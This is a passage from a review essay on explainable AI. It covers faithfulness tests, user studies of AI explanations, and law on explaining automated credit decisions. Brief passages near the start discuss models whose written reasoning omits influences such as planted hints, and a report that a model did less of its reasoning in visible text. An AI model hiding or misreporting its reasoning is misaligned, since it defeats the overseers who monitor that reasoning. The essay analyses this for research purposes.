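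This is a particular risk for the alignment conception, because people who only demand acceptable reasons may get a worse description of an unchanged model. If they object to a model's reasons, they need to change how it decides and then check its decisions. A norm of accuracy is different because researchers can test whether an explanation meets it, and Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding models for explanations that improve predictions.

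Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone helps only while the model reasons in words people can read. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

### What the tests take an explanation to be

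Each of these tests assumes something about what an explanation has to do, and each would let through some explanations that are poor in other ways:

| Test | What an explanation must do | A poor explanation that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambling the weights | Change when the network changes | Random noise |
| Planting a hint | Mention the hint | One that mentions the hint and omits every other influence |
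| Tracing a circuit | Match the steps that researchers found | One that repeats the researchers' mistakes |
| Predicting similar cases | Improve the predictions | Program B's steps, as an account of Program A |
| Trying out an edit | Name a change that alters the output | "Earn 8,000 more", for an applicant who asked about renting |
| Injecting a concept | Depend on the altered activity | An alarm that reacts to anything unusual |

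The tests also need a standard to compare explanations with, which is sometimes another explanation. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, compared people's explanations of eight language models' decisions with the words that integrated gradients picked out. The match was weak even for the best model, with a correlation 0.21 above that for randomly chosen explanations. They treated integrated gradients as showing what influenced the models' decisions, but acknowledged that researchers had no consensus on which method to use. Bilodeau and colleagues later found that integrated gradients can be wrong about the effects of small changes, so a poor match could come from errors in either the people's explanations or the method.

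*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test of faithfulness based on the model's own answers. The model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question again with the rewritten explanation as input. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that always followed the explanation it was given would pass every time, so the test shows that an explanation can influence an answer, not that it describes how the model reached its original answer.

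The hint experiments count leaving out an influence as a fault. On the communication conception, whether it is one depends on the listener, because people normally expect an explanation to give one or two causes rather than a full list. A model's failure to mention a hint matters little to a student who wants help with a sum, but it badly misleads a safety auditor who takes the written reasoning to contain everything that influenced the answer.

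The prediction test comes closest to combining two conceptions of explanation, because being able to predict a model's behavior in new cases is also part of Páez's test for understanding it. But in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the explanations were given to other language models, which may not learn from them as a person would. None of these tests checks whether a reason is a good one. A model that wrote "I recommend refusal because this applicant rents" could pass every test that applies to it, whether or not renting should count against the applicant.

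## Studies of how people explain and use explanations

Testing the communication conception requires evidence of how people explain things to one another and what they can do with the explanations they receive.

### Explanations in real conversations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, collected 398 dialogues containing explanations. The largest group, 145, came from Supreme Court transcripts. The rest came from journalists' interviews, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers labelled each part of a dialogue by its function, such as asking a why-question, giving an explanation or acknowledging one, and then studied the order of the parts.

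A typical dialogue contained several questions, explanations and acknowledgements. In the interviews and court transcripts, listeners also disputed explanations, and the two sides argued before going back to explaining. This fits Baber and colleagues' view that explaining leaves room for dispute. Hardly anyone argued with a chatbot, perhaps because the chatbots of the time couldn't have sustained an argument.

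The researchers used these patterns to write rules for which move in a conversation can follow which. After an explanation, for example, the listener may acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or start an argument. To test the rules, they had 14 people play Ticket to Ride, a game in which players compete to build railway routes between cities. A program tracked the opponent's gaze to predict their next routes, and a hidden person put the predictions into words. In one exchange, the player heard that the opponent was building towards Houston, objected that the opponent was going to El Paso, and got a revised prediction that agreed with the objection.

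Of the 101 dialogues in these games, 96 followed the rules. In the other five, players made two moves at once, such as asking a follow-up question while starting an argument. The result is weaker than it looks because the hidden person was following the rules, so only the players could break them.

The rules contain no step for checking whether the listener has understood. An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton had a separate stage in which the explainer examines the listener to check this. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their dialogues, where listeners simply said that they had understood. If people normally explain things this way, some listeners probably leave with a misunderstanding that neither side has noticed.

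### What practitioners ask for

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers who study models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 had used post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-five disliked that they couldn't have a conversation about an explanation, and 24 brought up dialogue before the interviewers did. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis.

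Nearly everyone also wanted to know how far to trust the explanations. One complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!", and 24 wanted the system to state the accuracy of each explanation during the conversation. Their worry was justified, because only eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood how any other method they used worked. These practitioners therefore wanted both communication and representation, since they wanted a conversation made up of explanations they could trust to be faithful.

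Seventeen also wanted the system to choose the explanation method. That would save them effort but hide a choice that can change the explanation. For example, tenancy can get −5 points or none, depending on the reference applicant.

All the interviewees used or studied models that judge other people. The people being judged, such as refused applicants, may want something different. Interviews also can only record what people expect to find helpful.

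### The explanations people prefer

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, which proposes the standards of model-fit and world-fit, starts from what ordinary people look for. Ten people, all with university degrees, judged product reviews while thinking aloud. They tended to trust short reviews in plain words and reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted reviews that were long or polished, or that kept urging people to buy. These cues sometimes misled them. One participant who had believed that fake reviews were long and polished found out during the study that many are not.

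The researchers then had ChatGPT 5.0 label reviews as real or fake and give reasons. They instructed it to name cues like those from the interviews and to describe the impression each would make on a reader. In a second prompt, they asked it to turn these reasons into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" for a shopper. For this step it had only its earlier output, not the review.

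Next, 166 people recruited online compared these explanations with a more traditional kind, the review with its important words highlighted. Each person saw both kinds for six reviews and rated which was better on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (language much better). In the results below, d is the average rating divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large.

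| Quality | Average rating | d |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with deciding | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Participants rated the language-based explanations better on all six qualities, but these are hardly six separate findings. The correlation was about 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability and about 0.96 between trust and help with deciding, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Participants seem to have formed one overall impression and given similar ratings for everything except mental effort. The study is therefore strong evidence that people liked the language-based explanations, but weak evidence that they understood more. A participant who agrees that an explanation was "easier to understand" is reporting a feeling, which Páez doesn't accept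 as a test of understanding.

The two kinds of explanation were about different models. The highlighted words came from a classifier built to detect fake reviews. ChatGPT labelled the reviews itself and wrote the language-based explanations without using that classifier. The researchers write that the prompt was not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. ChatGPT's explanations may have had some connection with its own labels, because the prompt also told it to base the labels on cues such as language style and level of detail. But it had to give the label before the reasons, and the researchers did not test whether removing a cue from a review would change the label. Participants found the highlights arbitrary, but the highlights may well have been more faithful than the language-based explanations.

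One of the explanations shows how a weak reason can sound convincing. The review praised a toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. According to the explanation, this contradiction made the story unbelievable, but a parent with two children could buy the same toy twice. The review was fake, so participants saw a poor reason for a correct answer. Because ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly, the study can't show whether people would have been just as satisfied with a fluent explanation of a mistake.

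People can also benefit from a format they dislike. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting helped people even when the highlighted words were chosen at random.

Language-based explanations can be more closely connected to a model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on "XAIstories", in which a language model turns SHAP values or counterfactuals into a short narrative. General users found the narratives more convincing than SHAP values alone in 93 per cent of cases, and than counterfactuals alone in 90 per cent. The SHAP narratives also tended to greatly improve people's scores on an objective test of their understanding of the model's reasoning. These scores are much better evidence for the communication conception than a preference is, because they show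 that participants learned something about the model. However, what they learned did not affect how often they agreed with it.

### Better decisions or more agreement

An explanation can improve people's decisions without improving their understanding, even if better understanding also leads to better decisions. Suppose a lender's program is right on 70 out of 100 applications, and loan officers can overrule it. A new explanation leads them to follow the program on 10 more of these applications, regardless of whether it is right. They avoid 7 mistakes and make 3 new ones, so their accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, even though they are no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

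Researchers can distinguish the two effects by measuring responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overruled 40.0 per cent of the incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

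Marusich and colleagues ran a larger test of language-based explanations. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Those with explanations followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy was not measurably different. A gain as small as the one in the loan example could easily have gone undetected. The more persuasive explanations also seemed to make people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

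Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 49.8 per cent after the answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76 per cent of the time, so they could probably have done much better by accepting its answers. An explanation that helped them calibrate their reliance should have led them to accept its answers more often.

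Some evidence is more favourable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI system was unreliable. It also notes that people are more likely to question a decision when a visual explanation conflicts with a written one. The conflict gives them something to investigate that a single coherent account would not.

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation.

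The improvement over people working alone was larger in studies where the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The pattern would also appear if explanations only made people follow a good system more often. AI helped people most when it was better than them at the task, and in those cases agreeing with it more often improves results even without any understanding.

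Performance is therefore a fair test of the communication conception only if it includes how people respond to mistakes and is measured on the right task. Most of these participants were deciding whether to accept a prediction about somebody else, as a loan officer would. Our applicant needs to work out what to do before applying again, or to notice that the lender has used a wrong fact about them, and might manage either without being able to judge the lender's other predictions.

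### Explanations selected for their usefulness

Performance can also determine which explanations people get. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* describes a system of three language-model agents. One writes explanations of the patterns in a dataset, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions to make the explanations and predictions consistent. The cycle repeats until the prediction error stabilizes. The system then combines the resulting explanations, which work about equally well, into one.

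The explanations helped a prediction agent better predict which customers would leave a company, how long patients would survive and what viewers of a live-streaming platform would click on. But this doesn't show that a loan officer or an applicant would make better decisions after reading them.

The paper also uses "faithful" in an unusual sense, for explanations that match the true relationships in the data rather than how a particular model works. In one demonstration of why this matters, it generates 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula, trains several accurate models on them, and finds that the models' SHAP values differ. In the true formula, heavy use of available credit counts for slightly more than late payments (25 against 24), but for one of the networks the order is reversed (22.6 against 25.4).

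The paper takes this as evidence that single explanations are unreliable. But each set of values could be correct for its own model, since different models can reach similar scores in different ways. Our applicant wants to know why this lender refused them. If they applied to two lenders whose models gave different weight to a missed payment, they should get two different explanations. A single account of what actually predicts repayment would be wrong about at least one of the refusals.

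### Asking questions instead of reading a dashboard

The practitioners who wanted to converse with models assumed that conversation would help them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people on a task much like our example. Participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first by themselves and then with advice from an AI system. Some could explore explanations on a dashboard. Others got the same kinds of explanation in a chat, by choosing from a list of questions. A third group used a chat run by a language model and could ask questions in their own words.

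Compared with the dashboard, the chat brought limited improvements in understanding and trust. People relied too much on the system with either one, and the language model made this worse. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand a system after exploring some explanations. Fluent answers may strengthen the illusion by making explanations seem more plausible.

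A much smaller study found a clearer benefit. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, gave five people with healthcare backgrounds a chat and a dashboard for the same heart disease model. When asked which feature had contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most for patients in general, because the dashboard showed the local and global rankings side by side.

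The chat itself confused one participant, who was asked what kind of model made the predictions and described the language model that ran the conversation instead of the heart disease model. These numbers are uncertain because the study had only five participants, but they suggest that a conversation can help people by limiting the answer to the question they asked.

The chat is also designed so that its language model cannot misreport results. The language model only interprets the question and decides which explanation method to run. The software then displays the results in fixed templates, without passing them to the language model. Barbu and colleagues measured how well people answered questions and how they rated the two tools, but not whether they would have followed wrong predictions. Ratings are a poor guide to that. In a study of 223 dermatologists cited in the paper, reported trust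 accounted for at most 24 per cent of the variation in how much they relied on a system.

### Correcting what people read into an explanation

People feel they understand more than they do partly because they draw conclusions an explanation can't support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied how this happens by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants saw three kinds of explanation of a model's score for a fictional applicant who wanted a higher credit limit: feature attributions, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how the score would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same.

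The participants generally read correctly what each explanation showed. When the researchers asked for information it didn't show, the participants rarely said it was missing and instead made assumptions. Four thought a negative attribution indicated how to change the feature, and one concluded that the applicant should increase every feature with a negative attribution. In our loan example, the missed payment has a negative attribution, so by the same reasoning the applicant should miss more payments. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this kind of inference is unreliable.

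Seven of the nine participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important, and all nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the curves. The loan formula shows why steepness is misleading. Each missed payment lowers a tenant's score by 25 points, while each extra thousand of income raises it by 1, so the line for missed payments is far steeper. Yet compared with an owner who has no income and no missed payments, our applicant gains 45 points from income and loses 20 for the missed payment.

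Xuan and colleagues then showed the participants all three explanations, which together contained every answer. Many still relied on the explanation they had found most intuitive, and some thought the others confirmed what they had wrongly inferred from it. An ordinary chat didn't reliably correct the participants either. It gave them the right information by answering each question with a suitable explanation, but it didn't tell them why their first conclusion was unsupported.

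The researchers therefore built a chat system that does both. If someone looking at a curve asks which feature matters most, it first explains why the curve can't show this, then gives them a feature attribution. The language model works from a written list of what each kind of explanation can and cannot show, and ordinary software calculates the explanations from the credit model.

To test it, they divided 316 people into groups. Some saw only attributions or curves with a short note on what these meant. Others could also use the chat, either in full or in a version that only pointed out the limits of the explanation. Then, without the chat, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. For six of these, the right answer was that the explanation did not contain the information needed. The table shows how often people recognised this.

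| Help before the test | Attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chat that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chat that also gave a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the four questions that the explanation did answer, which were about the attributions, rose from 67.6 per cent with the note to 80.4 per cent with the full chat. If hearing about these limits several times had simply taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often, their accuracy on these questions should have fallen. The test came straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

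This result supports the communication conception more strongly than the fake-review study does. Participants learned from an exchange that responded to their questions and mistakes, and they could apply what they learned to new cases. The exchange also depended on faithful content. The chat could correct people only because its designers knew what each explanation did and didn't show about the model.

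Most of this would not have shown up in ratings. The full chat did not significantly change how easy people found the explanations to understand. People who saw attributions and were only told about their limits understood them better than people who had just the note, but rated them as less detailed. A lender that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the warnings that prevent mistakes.

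While they had access to the chat, participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. The researchers used a language model to sort these questions, and it classed 77.5 per cent as going beyond what the on-screen explanation could answer. Participants shown attributions most often asked what the applicant should change. Participants may have asked some questions only to reach the minimum, but the questions suggest that a single refusal letter could cover little of what an applicant wants to know. The test covered only what the model did, not whether the score was fair.

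## Laws, court rulings and disputed decisions

If a rejected applicant says the lender gave no explanation and the lender says it did, a court or regulator may have to decide who is right. To do so, it needs a view of what counts as an explanation.

### The customer who was refused a phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). These facts come from the court's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

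CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents or a contract requires such a decision, but in those two cases people can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, so scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to one.

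Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although a phone company had refused her for poor credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this information was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, but the city authorities declined to enforce the ruling.

CK challenged that too, and the next court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert named her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also said the company should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. This is close to a pure form of the representation conception, since someone with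 everything the expert named could recalculate the score.

### What the Court requires

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It first compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word for "meaningful" emphasises usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish importance, while the English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

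The main requirements correspond roughly to the three conceptions:

| Requirement | What it means for our applicant | Closest conception |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data | The lender cannot give a reason that its formula doesn't use | Representation |
| Be concise, intelligible and easily accessible | A complex formula, or a log of every step, is not enough | Communication |
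| Enable the person to express a view and contest the decision | The applicant must be able to understand the reasons before objecting | Alignment, in part |

The last match is only partial because a lender can meet the requirement without showing that its rule is fair. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, point out that the GDPR contains no explicit duty to justify a decision. The regulation gives our applicant a chance to object to the tenancy term, but no standard for judging the objection.

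The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, for example "With an income of 53,000 you would have passed". But the applicant must also be able to understand which of their data the lender used, and the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds "and how they have been used". The lender therefore has to mention tenancy. It is less clear whether the lender also has to say that renting counts only when combined with a missed payment, or that an owner with the same record would have got the loan.

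Companies often object that their formulas are secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. So a judge might see the term −10mr while our applicant receives only a summary of it. The Court also held that complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain, so a lender can't avoid that duty by using a more complicated model.

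The ruling also makes it harder to answer an individual with general statistics. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had each required companies to disclose only the weights of factors across all cases. Suppose that one in twenty of the lender's applicants is a tenant with one missed payment, and no other tenants have missed any. Tenancy then lowers the average score by only half a point, even though it decided our applicant's case. An explanation of the principles applied to that person's own data should show that tenancy was decisive.

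In March 2025, within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority (the Datenschutzbehörde) wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to alert its members to the right of access in credit scoring.

### Decisions that involve AI without being fully automated

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice read this broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that a score itself counts as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision may still fall outside the rule.

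Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has no such limit. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 requires less information about the model than the CJEU does, but more about the people and rules around it.

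Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those obligations, so lawyers could dispute whether the delay covers it.

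Our applicant may not be able to use Article 86 in any case. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive does so for credit scoring. Article 18(8) of the directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic, risks, significance and effects. "Involves" is much easier to satisfy than "solely". However, "to the extent" could also mean that Article 86 still covers anything the directive leaves out.

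### American rules on refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether people or machines made the decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Telling an applicant only that they fell short of the required score, for example by scoring 40 when they needed 48, is not enough.

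The rules require the stated reasons to be accurate, but little more. According to the official commentary, lenders may name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Our lender could probably comply by listing "missed payment" and "rents home". Both reasons are true, and the notice is short enough to read, but the applicant would not learn that the two factors interact. The lender also would not have to defend its use of tenancy, because the Act does not forbid it as it does race or sex. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people dispute errors in their credit files.

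### Whether people should have a right to an explanation

These laws could exist without a moral right to explanation. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right on the basis of informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers. One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder, and Huang and Grote mention that reports from previous jobs indicated it had not affected his work. He could use those reports only if he knew that the tests had counted against him.

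Taylor objected in 2024 that opaque systems may be unable to provide what this right requires. In Huang and Grote's summary of the objection, the available explanations can be insensitive to context and miss the facts that made the difference to a decision. Taylor would instead assess how automated systems affect society.

This objection is strongest against a demand for the model's reasons, which may not exist, or for a readable account of all its workings. It is weaker against what the CJEU requires, because a lender can rerun even an opaque model with a different income and see whether the result changes. If the lender can't say even which data its system used, the ruling puts the burden on the lender, which chose the system, and not on the applicant.

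Karlan and Kugelberg deny that there is a general right to an explanation. They and other critics worry that such a right would create a double standard by requiring more transparency about algorithms than we expect from service industries, public policy or even good science. The worry may be justified for phone contracts, since few people would expect a shop assistant to explain every refusal. But American law already holds humans who make loan decisions to the same standard as algorithms. Whether there is a double standard also depends on how much an explanation has to contain, since people already ask loan officers which facts counted.

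Buijsman defended explainable decisions in 2026. Huang and Grote add that the alternatives have drawbacks too, though they leave open how great a drawback is tolerable. Assessing a system's effects on society, or having independent bodies test it as they test medicines, could improve most decisions, but neither would give someone who received a bad decision grounds to contest it.

### Why a faithful explanation may not overturn a decision

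Even a true and clear explanation may fail to show that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make this precise by holding a lender to its own standards. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with the facts x will repay, and let τ be the probability the lender requires. By its own standards, the lender should approve a loan if

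p(x) > τ

The lender doesn't know p, so it uses an estimate p̂ from its model. It may also have the facts wrong, so it uses the recorded facts x̃. What it actually does is approve a loan if

p̂(x̃) > τ

An applicant who wants the decision overturned has to show that these two tests give different answers in their own case.

Suppose our applicant learns that a neighbour with the same income and payment record got a loan because the neighbour owns a home. The applicant thinks they are similar enough that they should get the same decision. If so, the lender made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been approving the neighbour.

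Freiesleben and colleagues use a small artificial model to prove that an explanation can expose a fault in a model without showing that the decision it explains was wrong. Each person has a value between 0 and 1, and the right rule is to approve everyone from 0.5 upwards, but the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.2, and the correct counterfactual explanation is that a value just over 0.25 would have been enough. The contrast between two such similar people exposes a fault in the model, but both should have been refused. Likewise, if LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan improves an applicant's chances, the model is probably wrong about some similar applicants, but its decision about this one may still be right.

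### Three kinds of evidence that can

Freiesleben and colleagues think a lender should reverse a decision when there is evidence that the data were wrong, that equally good models disagree, or that the model left out relevant facts.

**Wrong data** is the clearest case. Suppose the lender recorded our applicant's missed payment in error. The correct score is then 65, above the required 48, so under the lender's own formula the refusal must be overturned. The applicant doesn't have to show that the formula is accurate or fair. An error matters in this way only if correcting it changes the outcome. If the lender's only error were recording an income of 47,000 as 45,000, the corrected score would be 42 and the refusal would stand.

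Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but she may not get one, so it would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The GDPR already supports this, as the CJEU noted that people can check the accuracy of their data under the general right of access in Article 15, separately from the right to learn about the logic of an automated decision. Aisha should therefore ask for her data as well as an explanation.

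**Disagreement among equally good models** is evidence about the estimate p̂. The result of training depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the lender could have ended up with any of 100 formulas that predict repayment equally well, of which 70 would refuse our applicant and 30 would approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the formulas get this applicant wrong. In general, the probability that a formula chosen at random is wrong about someone is at least

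min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is a weaker ground than wrong data. The 30 per cent reflects how the lender chooses formulas, not the probability that this refusal is mistaken. If the applicant is too great a risk, the refusal is correct and the 30 formulas that would approve the loan are wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A split among models seems to belong in the first group, so an applicant whom half the models would approve has a good claim to have a person review the case, but not yet to a loan.

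**Facts that the model left out** can make a decision wrong even if the model is as good as its data allow. Suppose our applicant did miss a payment, but only because they were in hospital, and paid as soon as they came home. The formula doesn't take this into account. In a medical example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The explanation helps by showing him which assumption to challenge, but to challenge it he also needs to know something about his own illness.

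Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of evidence with a theorem showing that if a lender makes the best use of its data, considering more facts will not, on average, make more of its decisions wrong. The theorem holds for a lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay, but it can fail for a stricter one. For example, 100 applicants might look identical, 95 of whom would repay. A lender that requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment approves them all and makes 5 mistakes. New evidence then separates them into 60 who are certain to repay and 40 of whom 35 would. The lender refuses the 40, and 35 of those refusals are mistakes. The lender is still better off if it considers one default as bad as nine lost customers, but 35 people who would have repaid go without a loan. More evidence helps a lender apply its own standards, but it does not always lead the lender to treat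 more people correctly.

The applicant also has to persuade somebody that the hospital stay matters, because the lender has no model that includes it, so Freiesleben and colleagues expect such cases to end in negotiation.

They argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all this evidence. The right to express a point of view would let our applicant submit the hospital records. The right to an explanation could include how much equally good models disagree, and a chance to try other inputs on the model. Letting people try other inputs goes further than the CJEU has. The Court suggested telling people how a change in their data would affect the result, but did not give them the right to choose the change.

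### Challenging the rule instead of the result

None of this evidence helps an applicant whose record is correct but who objects to the tenancy term itself. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such objections aside and ask whether a decision meets the lender's standards, not whether those standards are acceptable.

A faithful explanation can be enough to support an objection to the standards used in a decision. Huang and Grote argue that if a job applicant learns "you would have got an interview if you had been white", that alone can justify a demand to revoke the decision, even if more experience would also have been enough and would have been a smaller change. The applicant can object even if the model's prediction was accurate, because an accurate prediction can still depend on something it should not.

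Getting the right explanation is difficult. A model might still reject a candidate if they were white, or if they were a man, but accept them if they were a white man. Ruling out discrimination on n characteristics requires checking 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses which combinations to report can easily leave out the damaging one. People who can question the model themselves avoid that problem but may not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote take up Vredenburgh's suggestion that case workers should help them.

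Our applicant has a damaging counterfactual, "you would have got the loan if you owned your home", but still has to identify a standard that the lender breached. If the law doesn't forbid lenders to consider tenancy, the applicant has to argue that it should, or that tenancy is a proxy for something lenders are forbidden to consider.

### Justifying university places

Tajouri and colleagues studied what happens when an institution explains a system but people want it justified. They use "justification" to mean reasons that the affected person can find reasonable. In their loan example, "your income is below the threshold" is an explanation, but it leaves open who set the threshold and why. A justification might be that the lender set it to keep borrowers from taking on debts they can't afford.

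Parcoursup has allocated places at French universities since 2018. Its predecessor sometimes used lotteries to choose among equally good candidates for popular subjects. France's highest administrative court found that these lotteries had no legal basis. Students now list up to ten choices without ranking them, and universities assess applicants by their own criteria, some by hand and some with local algorithms. A matching procedure is meant to pair students with universities. About 23,000 rejected students a year appeal to the regional education authorities. Single departments can also receive between 500 and 1,000 requests, which they may answer with standard letters.

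Tajouri and colleagues find that the official answers fail in four ways:

| Basis of the answer | What the authorities offer | What rejected students want |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Help with a supposedly fairer algorithm | Advice on which courses to apply for |
| Legal and social norms | Compliance with the law | A place that reflects their school record |
| Values and motives | Efficient matching | Recognition as individuals |
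| Dialogue | Few chances to talk to anyone | A conversation with the people who run the course |

The students in the second row mostly don't dispute that the system is legal. They believe that good students deserve to study what they choose, and citing the law doesn't address that belief. An institution can therefore give a correct explanation and a valid legal justification without answering people's objection.

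Better justifications might not satisfy students. Places are limited, and the head of one psychology department admitted that very good candidates might be turned away. They described selection by grades, without regard to motivation, as "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". That may well be the true reason, and students would probably like it less than the standard letter.

Acceptance is a poor test of a justification. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company that rejects job applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Many people might accept this, although the real purpose could be to exclude poorer or ethnic minority applicants. Whether a justification is honest depends on how the decision came about, so someone still has to compare the justification with an explanation of the decision.

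### The case for justification in credit scoring

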